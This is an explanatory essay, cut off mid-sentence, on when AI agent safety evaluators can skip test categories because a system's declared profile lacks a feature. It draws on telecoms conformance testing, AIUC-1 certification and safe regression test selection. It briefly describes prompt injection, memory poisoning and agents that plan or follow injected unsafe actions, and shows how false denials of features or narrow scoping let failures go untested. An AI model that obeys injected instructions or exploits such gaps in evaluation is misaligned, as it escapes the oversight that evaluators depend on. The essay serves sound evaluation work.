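# When is it safe to skip AI safety tests because a system lacks a feature?

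## What it means to skip a category of safety tests

AI safety testing means putting an AI system in situations where it could cause harm and recording what it does. Evaluators, the people who run the tests, usually group them into categories, each aimed at one kind of failure, such as data leakage or misuse of code execution. Many systems lack the feature that a category concerns, so evaluators often skip the whole category. For example, a system that cannot run code seems to need no tests about running code. This practice, called pruning, saves time and money. It may also hide failures, depending on what the evaluator knows about the system and what "not applicable" means in the test results.

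### Agents, suites and applicability rules

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model to carry out tasks, not only to answer questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes four parts: the language model, which reasons and plans; perception modules for text, images and the output of tools; action modules that operate tools and other software; and a memory that carries information from one interaction to the next. Agent safety is distinct because agents can act. Filtering can stop a harmful sentence before it reaches a reader, but it can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

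A safety test consists of a starting situation (the tools, files and records the agent can reach), an input, which is often hostile, and a scoring rule. A test suite may hold hundreds or thousands of these tests. AgentHarm, a suite of harmful requests, has 110 basic tasks and 104 imitation tools. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 use fixed scoring rules, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. Seven use another language model to judge the agent's behaviour, and the other five use mixed methods or human rubrics.

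Few evaluators have the resources to test for everything. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, says that "not every risk is equally applicable to all apps". It advises organisations to list the common uses of an application, check which risks arise in each use, and judge whether those risks are material. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which covers tests of 17 applications, calls the choice of what to test "a non-trivial exercise".

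Pruning replaces much of that judgement with a mechanical step. The evaluator starts with a declared profile, which lists the features (tools, memory, input types and permissions) that a developer or operator says the system has. An applicability rule then pairs each test category with the features it requires. If the profile lacks a required feature, the category goes on the skip list.

The pairs can come from a document like the risk register in *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework that links each capability of an agent to the risks it brings. One entry covers the risk that a medical agent and a pharmacy agent working together might authorise a prescription without the required oversight. To turn such a register into an applicability rule, the evaluator has to infer that a system without the capability doesn't have the risk. This assumes that nothing else brings the risk, which the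 register may not show.

Researchers already use rules of this kind when they build benchmarks. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, combine 22 families of attack with 35 simulated scenarios, and run an attack only in scenarios that contain the tools, permissions and other conditions it needs. In their notation the valid combinations are

C = {(s, a) : a ∈ Applicable(s)},

where s is a scenario, a is an attack family, and Applicable(s) is the set of families whose requirements the scenario meets. A "stale approval" attack, for instance, exploits a permission that has lapsed, so it needs a scenario with a permission that can lapse. *EAST* (2026), on robots and other embodied systems, describes a similar check, which removes tests that lack a required interface, object or input. The excluded tests stay in a log, so that a reader can trace what dropped out.

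Asif and colleagues wrote their own scenarios, so they know which tools each one contains. An evaluator who receives a profile from a developer can be less sure which tools the system has. Whether an agent can fail depends on its reachable features, meaning everything the deployed system can do in its environment, declared or not. The applicability rule, however, uses only the declared features.

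### A customer-service agent

Imagine an online retailer with a customer-service agent. The developer declares that the agent chats with customers in text, looks up orders and pays refunds. The developer also declares that it has no code execution, no web browsing, no persistent memory (it keeps nothing once a chat ends) and no voice. The evaluator owns a suite of ten categories with 100 tests in each, and applies this rule:

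| Test category | Required feature | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Text chat | Run |
| Hostile prompts | Text chat | Run |
| Undesirable content | Text chat | Run |
| Inaccurate answers | Text chat | Run |
| Data leakage | Order lookup | Run |
| Misuse of business tools | Refunds | Run |
| Misuse of code execution | Code execution | Skip |
| Attacks through web pages | Web browsing | Skip |
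| Memory poisoning | Persistent memory | Skip |
| Voice attacks | Voice | Skip |

A full run would take 1,000 tests. The evaluator runs 600, and the retailer receives six scores and four entries that read "not applicable".

### Three meanings of "not applicable"

The same phrase in those four entries can mean that the evaluator cannot administer the test, that the agent cannot fail it, or that the agent can fail it but the evaluator considers the failure harmless. An evaluator can skip the test without losing anything only if the agent cannot fail it.

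The voice category consists of 100 recordings, which the evaluator cannot play to the retailer's agent because it has a text box and no microphone. That does not show how the agent would respond to the same words in writing. In one recording, for example, a caller might claim to be the account holder's husband and ask where her parcel is going. A customer could type the same request, and the agent might well give out the address.

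Sometimes evaluators skip a test because their tool can't run it, whatever features the agent has. The documentation for Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a tool that automatically attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, lists browser automation and computer use as "Not Supported". The tool would give no result on browsing even for an agent that browses the web, so evaluators should not count the missing result as a pass.

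Skipping a test that nobody can deliver leaves open whether the agent would behave safely, even though a full run would also find nothing. A rewritten test might settle the question. Some benchmarks score inconclusive trials separately from safe behavior. The rubric of *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) has one label for an agent that behaved safely and another for an agent that crashed, quit or misunderstood the task before it reached the unsafe step. Asif and colleagues likewise record an "Indeterminate" outcome when, for example, an unavailable tool keeps a trial from reaching a conclusion.

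Code execution is different. Suppose a test asks the agent to run a script that deletes the shop's order records, and the agent fails if the records are gone afterwards. The evaluator can easily give this test, since it is only a typed message. But if the agent has no way to run code or otherwise delete records, it cannot fail, because the records survive whether it refuses, agrees or misunderstands the request. The evaluator knows the result in advance and can skip the test without losing any information.

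This holds only for that scoring rule. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, counts an agent as unsafe if it follows injected instructions that conflict with its safety rules, "even when execution does not complete due to tool limitations or failures". It also counts an agent as unsafe if it plans a high-impact unsafe action. Under such scoring, the retailer's agent could fail the deletion test just by agreeing and drawing up the steps. Whether an agent can fail a test therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the reachable features, so an applicability rule based only on a list of features is incomplete.

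An evaluator who skips the memory category can make a judgement about harm without noticing. Many memory-poisoning tests plant a false rule in one chat and check whether the agent follows it in a later one. An agent that keeps nothing between chats cannot fail those tests, but if some of the tests carry out both steps in a single chat, it can fail them. An agent given a false rule about refunds, for example, could pay one before the chat ends, so the evaluator would be wrong to dismiss the failure just because the rule disappears afterwards.

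The protocol in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) attributes an unsafe answer to memory only if a matched run without memory is safe and the unsafe content can be traced to what the agent retrieved. If the agent is unsafe in both runs, the lack of memory did not protect it.

Evaluators have to judge harm as a normal part of testing. IMDA notes that data leakage could be less of a concern for a medical chatbot used internally, but still recommends a small set of simple tests for risks that an organisation considers immaterial. Skipping a test hides both the failure and the judgement about how harmful it is. Pass/fail scoring makes this problem worse. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that a binary result cannot distinguish a blocked attempt from an irreversible deletion or a data leak. An evaluator who thinks a failure is minor would do better to record it and grade its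 severity.

The loss from skipping a category of tests is the number of those tests that the deployed agent would fail if someone delivered them. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent would fail none of the code execution tests and six of the memory poisoning tests, and that nobody has tried the voice tests in written form. Skipping code execution would then miss no failures. Skipping memory poisoning would miss six failures, however trivial the evaluator thinks they are, and skipping voice would miss an unknown number.

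A system that passes a test once may still be able to fail it, because agents vary from one run to the next. When Asif and colleagues repeated their tests, the failure rate for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 3% with one attempt to 8% with five. So one clean trial of the code-execution category would not show that it is safe to skip.

### How pruning differs from selection and reduction

Software engineers call running every test "retest-all", and they have long looked for ways to avoid it. Two of their methods are similar enough to pruning to be confused with it.

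Regression test selection means choosing which existing tests to rerun after a program has changed. Das and Gary (2025), in *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments*, start with an original version, a modified version and a test suite, and define the problem as finding a subset of the suite with which to test the modified version. Engineers call a selection safe if it keeps every existing test that would reveal a fault. Pruning differs in that it doesn't require an earlier version for comparison, and the retailer's agent may never have been given the 400 skipped tests in any form.

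Test-suite reduction, also known as minimization, removes tests that other tests in the suite make redundant. Ruland and Lochau (2022), in *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies*, illustrate it with a small program that contains three bugs. After the first repair, the tester adds a new test and drops an old one, because the remaining tests already exercise every branch of the code. After the second repair, the new test passes by accident, while the old one would have caught the third bug. Reduction thus assumes that another test checks for the same problem. An evaluator who prunes memory-poisoning tests assumes instead that there is nothing for them to check, and so need not keep even one to represent the rest.

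### Soundness is relative to a suite

A skip is sound if the deployed agent could not fail any of the skipped tests. The pruned run then finds every failure that a full run of the same suite would find, though both may miss other ways the agent could cause harm.

A test suite can miss many of the ways an agent could fail in the real world. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted from each of three agent-safety benchmarks a compact set of safety rules that would prevent the failures in it. They then gave the agent these rules and tested it on newly generated cases for the same tools. More than 20% of the new cases still led to unsafe behaviour. Their examples include a transfer of funds to an outdated or ambiguous account number, a mistake that a refund agent could also make. If none of the retailer's 1,000 tests involves an outdated account number, running all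 of them would miss this failure too, so skipping some of them is not the cause.

The form of the tests also limits which failures they can detect. Microsoft notes that its tests for sensitive data leakage are single-turn and only in English. Asif and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completions was 5% with one turn and 22% over full-length conversations. A suite of one-turn tests would miss most of those failures even if the evaluator ran every category. So after a justified skip, the retailer may still have a poor picture of the agent's safety, but running the skipped tests would not have improved it.

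### Where opinions divide

There are three main views on when to skip a category of safety tests. One is to trust the declaration of the system's features and test only those it lists, much as a certifier works within an agreed scope. A stricter view is to skip a category only after proving that the feature's absence makes failure impossible. The third is to run every category, either in full or by sampling tests from each.

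The decision to skip a category of safety tests depends on whether the system's declared features are accurate and stay accurate after deployment, whether failures stay within the category that a feature suggests, and how many faults the smaller suite misses. No published study appears to have counted the failures that evaluators miss when they drop tests from an AI agent's safety suite based on the agent's declared features. The closest measurements come from conventional software testing, and applying them to agents is an inference.

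## The case for testing only what a system declares

Supporters of this view want evaluators to test everything a developer declares about a system and skip the rest. Telecoms engineers worked out a detailed version of this approach in the early 1990s, and at least one company that certifies AI agents now follows a similar one. In both, someone other than the developer examines the declaration, and some later tests can show that it was false.

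### How telecoms laboratories choose tests

A communication protocol is a set of rules for how systems exchange messages. Protocol standards make many functions optional, so two products can follow the same standard and still have different functions. The international standard ISO/IEC 9646 sets out how laboratories should test such products. The *Tutorial on protocol conformance testing* (1991), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), explains the method.

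The process starts with a questionnaire that asks about each capability. The people who write the protocol standard or its test suite write the questions, and the product's supplier answers them. Engineers call the completed form an implementation conformance statement. ISO/IEC's *Implementation Conformance Statements* (1995), the part of the standard that governs these forms, says the questions should cover all requirements and all optional and conditional functions. A supplier whose product lacks a feature therefore has to answer "No" rather than omit it from the form.

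ATM Forum's *Implementation Conformance Statement (ICS) Proforma Style Guide* (2000), from an industry group that developed network standards, gives a short example about calls. The guide leaves the last column blank. Suppose a supplier fills it in like this:

| Item | Function | Status | Supplier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incoming call | Mandatory | Yes |
| 2 | Outgoing call | Optional | No |

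The ATM Forum advises authors to keep the questions simple and give each a single meaning. The form should cover whether a product supports a certain message, but not how the product responds to a faulty version of that message, which can only be found by testing. Likewise, in the example of the online retailer's customer-service agent, the developer can declare whether the agent has a refund tool, but an evaluator has to test whether it refuses a fraudulent refund.

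The laboratory next reviews the statement on paper. It checks that the answers agree with one another and with the minimum that the protocol standard requires. A "No" beside incoming calls would fail this review, since that function is mandatory. Some requirements depend on other answers. ETSI gives the example

IF P THEN m ELSE o,

which makes a function mandatory (m) if the product has capability P and optional (o) if it doesn't. A supplier that claims P but denies the function has broken the rule, and the laboratory can see this without switching the product on. The review can't catch a false answer that fits with all the others. A supplier that wrongly denies outgoing calls would pass, because the standard allows products without them.

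Then the laboratory selects the tests. The designers of the test suite link each test to entries on the form through an expression that comes out true or false. For a test in which the product has to place a call, the expression might be:

Run the test IF outgoing call = Yes.

The supplier answered "No", so the expression is false and the laboratory skips the test. It fills in practical details for the remaining tests, such as network addresses, from a second document the supplier provides, then runs them.

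Such expressions can also contain AND, OR and NOT. NOT could be useful in AI safety, because the lack of a feature sometimes makes a test more relevant. For example, the retailer's agent stores nothing after a chat ends, so an evaluator might ask it what it promised a customer last week to see whether it makes up an answer. That test would carry the condition "NOT persistent memory", and a rule that only removes tests for missing features would never select it.

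### How a false answer comes to light

ETSI describes two kinds of mandatory test. Capability tests check whether the product's observable capabilities match the supplier's statement. Behaviour tests check how the product responds to messages sent in many different sequences and timings. If a supplier falsely claims that a product can make outgoing calls, the laboratory selects the outgoing-call tests and the product fails them.

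A false denial is harder to catch because it removes the tests that would expose it. The laboratory tests the product against the requirements listed in the statement "and against those requirements only". It may still find out by accident, because each test lists the expected responses at each point, and a catch-all entry gives a "fail" for anything else. A product that unexpectedly placed a call during another test could fail this way.

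Telecoms engineers can tolerate this weakness because conformance testing, as ETSI describes it, mainly aims to make it more likely that different products work together, and excludes performance and robustness. A product with an undeclared ability to place calls can still receive them. A false denial matters more to a safety evaluator. If the retailer's agent can run code after all, it may be able to delete the order records, and the tests that would show this were skipped because the developer answered "No". The telecoms method is therefore good evidence that laboratories can select tests consistently from a supplier's answers, but weaker evidence that they can rely on a "No" when that answer is the reason for thinking a system safe.

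ETSI's notation separates having a feature from using it, and some standards mark a feature as "optional to be implemented, prohibited from use". That distinction would help here, because the retailer's declaration of "no code execution" could mean either that the agent has no code interpreter or that it has one that a setting keeps switched off. In the second case, someone could make the skipped tests relevant by changing the setting. A profile with separate columns for "present" and "in use" would let the evaluator see which case applies.

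### Capability scoping for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) develops AIUC-1, a private standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. In July 2026 it described the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists "scoping by capabilities, architecture, and deployment context" among the evidence the standard can supply. The company also keeps a public registry of which requirements apply under its scoping method.

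The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements. Many could apply to almost any agent, such as those on leaks of personal data, harmful outputs and hostile prompts. Others are relevant only to agents with a particular ability, such as the requirement for safeguards against known vulnerabilities in code that an agent writes, or the requirement that outside experts test an agent's use of tools at least every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says that AIUC-1 has set requirements for voice generation, automation, code generation and text generation, so a voice agent is tested for voice-specific risks "rather than a generic checklist". By that description, the retailer's agent would be tested on tool use but not on voice.

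Assessors can also use declared features to decide what to attack. AIUC gives a hypothetical example, much like the retailer's agent, in which an agent might attempt an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The operator limits the agent to approved tools and caps its transactions, then gives the assessor the configuration and tool-call records. The operator has declared a refund tool, so the assessor attacks that tool and tests whether the agent can exceed its declared authority. The assessor also tries to make the agent take other unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. A final report records the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk.

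AIUC counts much more than tools as part of the system. An assessment may have to cover the model and its version, instructions, memory, credentials, other agents the system works with, points where a human must approve an action, and the environment the system runs in. A developer who declares all this gives the evaluator more to check than one who writes "no browsing, no code, no memory".

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, starts from capabilities too. Its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025) traces risks to an agent's components, design and capabilities, such as running code or using the internet, and links them to technical controls. An organisation can use a framework like this to set aside the risks of capabilities its agent lacks. Risks from the components and design would remain, however few capabilities the agent has.

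Selecting tests this way would be easier if every developer described agents in the same format. AIUC-1 suggests one, an "agent card" that declares an agent's capabilities, tools and permissions, but makes it optional. If the card lists only what the agent has, an evaluator who finds no mention of memory can't tell whether the agent has none or the developer forgot to mention it. A form modelled on the telecoms conformance statements in ISO/IEC 9646 would require the developer to answer "Yes" or "No" for memory.

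### Relevance and cost

Supporters argue that testing an absent feature means testing a different system. To test the retailer's agent for attacks through web pages, the evaluator would have to give it a browser. Any failure would then be in an agent that the retailer doesn't operate. According to ETSI, telecoms laboratories aren't allowed to require a product to have more features than the protocol demands or the supplier normally sells. A supplier may choose to switch on extra features to make testing easier.

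AIUC similarly argues that assessing a language model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment has suitable controls. The same model might power both the retailer's agent and a programming assistant that runs code. Tests of the programming assistant would reveal little about how the retailer's agent handles refunds.

This is a good argument for skipping the web tests, since the evaluator would have to alter the agent to run them. It doesn't cover tests the evaluator can give the agent as it stands. The code-execution tests are typed messages, and someone could transcribe the voice recordings. Both would test the retailer's real system, so the evaluator would need some other reason to expect no failures.

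Testing only what a system declares saves effort, which matters because nobody can test everything. ETSI calls exhaustive testing of protocol behaviour "unrealistic and impractical for technical and economical reasons". Pruning removes 400 of the retailer's 1,000 tests. Suppose the retailer runs its suite every three months, the longest gap that AIUC-1 allows between several kinds of outside test, and attempts each test five times. Pruning would then save 8,000 of 20,000 attempts a year.

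The evaluator could use those 8,000 attempts on tests the agent is more likely to fail. GPT-4o failed much more often over full-length conversations in the tests by Asif and colleagues, so long conversations about refunds might reveal failures that no number of code-execution tests would find. The number of attempts is only a rough guide to cost, though. Typed tests with automatic scoring may cost very little to run, while tests that need simulated websites or audio take more work to set up. An evaluator who skips only the cheap tests may save little money while losing some information.

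### Comparable results

Two evaluators who rely on their own judgement may choose different tests for the same agent. One might drop the data leakage tests because the agent sees only order records, while the other keeps them for the same reason. Their scores would then differ even if the agent behaved identically. If both applied the same applicability rule to the same declared profile, they would run the same 600 tests.

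Telecoms standards bodies put great weight on being able to compare results from different laboratories. ETSI expects standard forms, tests and procedures to make this possible, so that laboratories can accept each other's reports and suppliers don't have to pay for the same tests twice. ETSI's *Guide for the implementation of the ISO/IEC 9646 Conformance Assessment Process (CAP)* (1993) gives comparability as the reason for standardising the process. It also reports that, despite the written standard, people had implemented the process in different ways with different tools, which made the tools hard to compare and often difficult and costly to combine in one laboratory.

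Also, even if different evaluators' results for the same agent are comparable, results for different agents may not be. Suppose a rival shop has an agent that browses the web but otherwise matches the retailer's. Under the rule, the rival's agent would get 700 tests and the retailer's would get 600, so a buyer could directly compare the two only on the six categories they share.

Another drawback of a common rule is that everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. If the rule wrongly excludes the voice category for text-based agents, every evaluator will miss the same failures. AIUC, which sells assurance and discloses its commercial interest, similarly warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If evaluators chose tests independently, their results would be harder to compare, but the evaluators would be less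 likely to all miss the same failures.

### Honest scores

Supporters also argue that irrelevant tests make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the retailer's agent fails 60 of the 600 tests that apply to it. Its failure rate is

60 / 600 = 10%.

Now suppose the evaluator adds the other 400 tests and the agent passes them all, because it lacks the features it would need to fail them. The rate becomes

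60 / (600 + 400) = 6%.

The agent has not changed, and it still fails the same 60 tests. A developer could lower the failure rate further by choosing a suite with more irrelevant tests. With 1,400 of them, the rate would be 3%.

Trivial passes also distort comparisons. Suppose all ten categories apply to a more capable agent, which fails ten tests in each, for a failure rate of 10%. If the retailer's agent also fails ten tests in each of its six categories, the two agents perform equally well wherever both can fail. Yet a full run would give the retailer's agent a failure rate of 6%. That agent does have fewer ways to fail, which a buyer may well want to know, but the buyer can't tell from the 6% alone how much is due to that and how much to the agent's behaviour.

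This is a strong argument for leaving trivial passes out of the score, but a weaker one for skipping the tests, because the evaluator could run all ten categories and report a separate score for each. The 400 trivial passes would then not dilute the scores for the other categories.

Leaving out tests because of what a system declares can also produce a misleading score. Suppose the evaluator runs the memory-poisoning category after all and the agent fails six of the 100 tests. The total is now 66 failures in 700 tests, so the failure rate has fallen from 10% to about 9.4% even though the evaluator has found more failures. Someone who saw only the two rates might think the agent had improved. Publishing the number of failures and tests in each category would prevent both this mistake and the dilution.

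### What the safeguards check

For supporters of scoping by declaration, the simplest safeguard is a record of what the laboratory left out. A telecoms test report lists every test in the standard suite, in order, and states whether the laboratory selected it, whether it ran to completion and what the verdict was. ETSI's later guide also lists a report on the paper review and a "selection agreement" among the records of the process. A reader can therefore compare the supplier's answers with the tests the laboratory ran.

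The reason for omitting a test also matters. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within organisations, requires an organisation to justify in writing each control it excludes. Controls are measures that reduce risk, but evaluators could justify omitted tests in the same way. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argue that even technically rigorous evaluations can offer little insight if evaluators report them selectively or unclearly. They propose a standard record of each evaluation's context.

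A written justification helps readers question a decision, but it may contain no new evidence. An entry in the retailer's report such as "memory poisoning: not applicable, because the agent has no persistent memory" would only repeat what the developer declared. A more useful entry would describe how the evaluator confirmed that the agent keeps nothing between chats, and whether any of the 100 tests take place within a single chat, since a lack of persistent memory doesn't justify skipping those.

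Independent review can supply some of this evidence. For high-risk uses, AIUC recommends that people separate from the developers challenge the risk classification, the test plan and the conditions of deployment. Under AIUC-1, accredited outside auditors assess the controls that apply, while AIUC runs repeated technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts.

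A review of code and logs is the most valuable of these safeguards for pruning, because it doesn't depend on the developer's own list. If an auditor finds a code interpreter in the configuration of the retailer's agent, or a record of the agent running a script, the profile is false. But an auditor who doesn't look in the right place can miss a feature. BSI, the British standards body, describes its part in AIUC-1 certification as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Such an audit could confirm that the retailer has a sound policy on tool permissions and still miss a tool that someone added in violation of it.

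The hostile prompts may also expose an undeclared feature, much as a telecoms product might place an unexpected call during another test. If an assessor testing the refund tool asks the agent to recalculate an order total and the agent runs a script to do it, the assessor learns that the agent can execute code. But if the scope excludes code execution, the assessor has no particular reason to look for it, so finding it would depend on luck.

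Reviewers can miss a problem because it lies outside the agreed scope. Schellman, a firm that carries out AIUC-1 assessments, says the process begins by defining which agents to assess, typically the highest-risk ones first if an organisation has several. Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent passes difficult cases to a second agent that can browse the web. AIUC includes other agents that take part in the work within the system boundary, so an assessor who followed its definition would notice the connection. An assessor who accepted a narrower scope might certify the first agent without examining how it could fail through the second.

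The operator also influences the tests through the standard itself. Under AIUC-1, the operator lists risks based on the system's capabilities and deployment, and outside experts must test the additional high-risk outputs that this list defines. If the retailer leaves a risk off the list because it believes the agent lacks the relevant feature, the experts may not test for it. They can challenge the omission only if they think of the risk themselves.

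Agents change after their assessment, so AIUC also wants a record of the exact configuration assessed and a list of changes that should trigger reassessment, including a new model, tool, data source, permission or form of memory. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a complete one when the operator can show which parts of the system the change does not affect. This lowers the cost of repeated testing, but it depends on operators noticing changes and judging their effects correctly.

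AIUC itself says certificates should inform an institution's judgement and never replace it, and that assurance doesn't guarantee safety. Buyers have had little time to learn how much weight a certificate for an AI agent deserves. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about several generations of compliance certificates, says each new one "finds its level over several cycles" as auditors compete, vendors learn and buyers become more careful. He places AIUC-1 at the start of that process.

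Even a flawless audit of the declared profile would not check whether the applicability rule skips the right tests. An auditor might search the retailer's code, settings and logs and confirm that the agent cannot process sound. The evaluator would then skip the voice category, as the rule requires, although the agent might still fail the same requests if they were typed. To catch those failures, a reviewer would have to read the skipped tests and ask whether the agent could fail them without a microphone.

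## The case for skipping only what is proved irrelevant

Supporters of a stricter view would skip a test only if someone can prove that it could not reveal a fault. Software engineers apply this standard in safe regression test selection, which chooses the tests to rerun after a program changes.

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) describes an algorithm for choosing which tests to rerun after a program changes, and proves that, under certain conditions, the algorithm never omits a test that would reveal a fault. It uses the program's code and a record of what each test did on the old version, whereas a telecoms laboratory relies on the supplier's answers.

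### Four kinds of test

Let P be the old version of a program, P′ the modified version, and T the test suite that the developers ran on P. Each test has an input and the output that the program's specification requires. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, distinguish four kinds:

- A test is obsolete if the new specification no longer allows its input or no longer requires its output.
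- A test is fault-revealing if P′ fails it.
- A test is modification-revealing if P and P′ give different outputs.
- A test is modification-traversing if it runs new or changed code in P′, or if it used to run code that P′ no longer contains.

Once testers have removed the obsolete tests, and if two other assumptions hold, these groups fit inside one another:

fault-revealing ⊆ modification-revealing ⊆ modification-traversing.

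P gave the right output on every test, so P′ can fail a test only by giving a different output. If P′ runs the same statements as P, in the same order and under the same conditions, its output will be the same. So a different output means the test ran different code.

Far more tests can traverse a modification than reveal a fault in it. One program that Rothermel and Harrold studied, which replaces patterns in text, has 5,542 tests. In one faulty version, 1,012 of them traverse the modification and 302 reveal the fault. In another, 4,658 traverse it and only three reveal the fault. A tester who ran one of those 4,658, as some methods of reducing test suites would allow, would have a 0.064% chance of finding the fault.

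### Why testers settle for a larger group

Testers would like to run only the fault-revealing tests, but no procedure can identify them exactly in every case. Suppose P prints the right answer, and P′ first calls another routine and then prints the same answer. P′ passes if the routine finishes and fails if it runs forever. A procedure that could always identify the fault-revealing tests could determine whether any given routine finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The same example rules out an exact procedure for the modification-revealing tests.

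The modification-traversing tests are easier to identify. An exact algorithm exists, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially. Rothermel and Harrold report that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the input. No efficient algorithm can solve it exactly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. (Here P and NP are classes of problems, not programs.)

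An efficient algorithm can still find a group that contains all the modification-traversing tests and perhaps a few others. Running the extra tests wastes time but never hides a fault. Some of this waste comes from comparing the text of the two programs. Ball (1998), in *On the Limit of Control Flow Analysis for Regression Test Selection*, notes that no procedure can always decide whether two pieces of code mean the same thing, so the algorithm treats any difference in wording as a change. If a programmer rewrites "x + 1" as "1 + x", the algorithm selects every test that runs that line.

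### A worked example

Rothermel and Harrold call their algorithm SelectTests. They illustrate it with a short procedure, avg, which averages the numbers in a file and returns an error if it meets a negative one. It has three tests:

| Test | Contents of the file | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Nothing | 0 |
| t2 | −1 | Error |
| t3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The algorithm represents the procedure as a control flow graph, with a node for each statement and arrows from each node to those that can come next. After declarations (D) and two opening statements (S1 and S2), avg reaches P3, which checks whether any numbers remain. If none do, S9 and S10 produce the result. Otherwise, P4 checks whether the next number is negative. If it is, S5 returns the error. If not, S6, S7 and S8 process the number, and avg goes back to P3.

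When the testers run the three tests on avg, they record which arrows each one follows:

| Arrows | Tests that follow them |
|---|---|
| entry→D, D→S1, S1→S2, S2→P3 | t1, t2, t3 |
| P3→P4 | t2, t3 |
| P4→S5, S5→exit | t2 |
| P4→S6, S6→S7, S7→S8, S8→P3 | t3 |
| P3→S9, S9→S10, S10→exit | t1, t3 |

A programmer then writes a modified version, avg2. It has an extra statement, S5a, just before S5, and it lacks S7, which the programmer deleted by mistake. SelectTests moves through both graphs together and compares them:

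1. From the entry, both versions go through D, S1, S2 and P3. The text matches, so the algorithm selects nothing and carries on.
2. If no numbers remain, both versions go from P3 to S9, S10 and the exit. The text matches again, so it selects nothing here either.
3. If a number remains, both versions go to P4. If that number is negative, avg goes to S5 but avg2 goes to S5a. The text differs, so the algorithm selects every test that followed P4→S5 in avg, which is t2.
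4. If the number isn't negative, both versions go to S6. After that, avg goes to S7 but avg2 goes to S8. The algorithm selects every test that followed S6→S7, which is t3.

The algorithm therefore selects t2 and t3. It omits t1 because avg and avg2 execute the same statements on an empty file. A method that ignored new code could miss t2, and one that ignored deleted code could miss t3.

The earlier a change comes in the procedure, the more tests it affects. If the programmer also altered the condition in P4, the algorithm would select t2 and t3 when it reached P4 and stop searching that branch. If the programmer added a check at the start of avg, the algorithm would select all three tests.

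SelectTests sometimes selects a test unnecessarily. In an example from Ball, a program checks condition A and later checks condition C. The new version changes what happens after C, but only when A is true. A test in which A is false runs the same statements in both versions, but SelectTests still selects it because it selects every test that reaches C by any route. Ball gives one algorithm that skips this test without taking longer, and slower ones that avoid more unnecessary tests. Rothermel and Harrold found no such case in the programs they studied.

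### The theorem and its proof

Rothermel and Harrold prove that SelectTests is safe for controlled regression testing, which means testing P′ under the same conditions as P.

The proof begins with any test that runs different code in the two versions. Its paths through the two graphs start out the same and then diverge. N and N′ are the last matching statements in the old and new versions. From there, arrows with the same label lead to statements with different text, C in the old version and C′ in the new one. The record from the old version shows that the test followed N→C.

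SelectTests compares every pair of statements that it can reach by matching paths, so it compares N with N′. When it finds that C and C′ differ, it selects every test that followed N→C, including this one. It therefore selects every modification-traversing test, and under controlled conditions these include every test that would reveal a fault.

To avoid looping forever, SelectTests marks the statements it has already compared. The proof depends on each mark also recording which new statement the old one was compared with, because one old statement may correspond to different new statements on different routes. A simple "visited" mark would make the algorithm unsafe. For example, Rothermel and Harrold give a small program that prints 1 for a certain input in its old version and 2 in its new one. With the simple mark, the algorithm could miss the tests that expose this difference.

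### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and a safe algorithm can omit a fault-revealing test if any of them is false.

The first is that P finished and gave the right output on every test. If avg had always returned the wrong number for an empty file, avg2 would make the same mistake, and SelectTests would omit t1 because nothing on its path had changed. In *Understanding and Improving Regression Test Selection in Continuous Integration*, Shi, Zhao and Marinov (2019) found that 29 of the 96 test failures they examined in Java projects had already occurred in the previous run. They suggest that a tool should copy the earlier result for a skipped test, so that developers still see the failure.

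The second assumption is that testers can identify obsolete tests and deal with them first. Suppose the owners of avg decide that an empty file should now produce an error, but nobody changes that part of the code. The old test t1 still expects 0. SelectTests would omit it, and the developers might not notice that the program no longer meets its specification. An obsolete test may also have a valid input that would reveal a fault. Rothermel and Harrold suggest running such inputs separately and treating any run that exceeds a time limit as a failure.

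The third assumption is that testers change nothing that could affect the output except the code. If they move a program to a computer with less memory, it may fail a test even though it runs the same statements as before. Randomness, timing and contact with the outside world can have similar effects. For Java programs, *Scaling Regression Testing to Large Software Systems*, by Orso, Shi and Harrold, also assumes that the libraries and the virtual machine (the software that runs the program) stay the same.

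Rothermel and Harrold accept that testers can't always control these conditions, but point out that if testers can't reproduce a timing effect, they can't be sure that any test covers it. That problem affects a full run too. They also suggest that when time is short, tests that run changed code are still the best ones to repeat. This may be good advice, but it isn't guaranteed to work without the third assumption. AI agents can break this assumption even when nobody has changed them, because they vary from one run to the next.

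### How much time it saves

Safe selection is worthwhile only if choosing the tests takes less time than running the ones it omits. Orso and colleagues write the saving as

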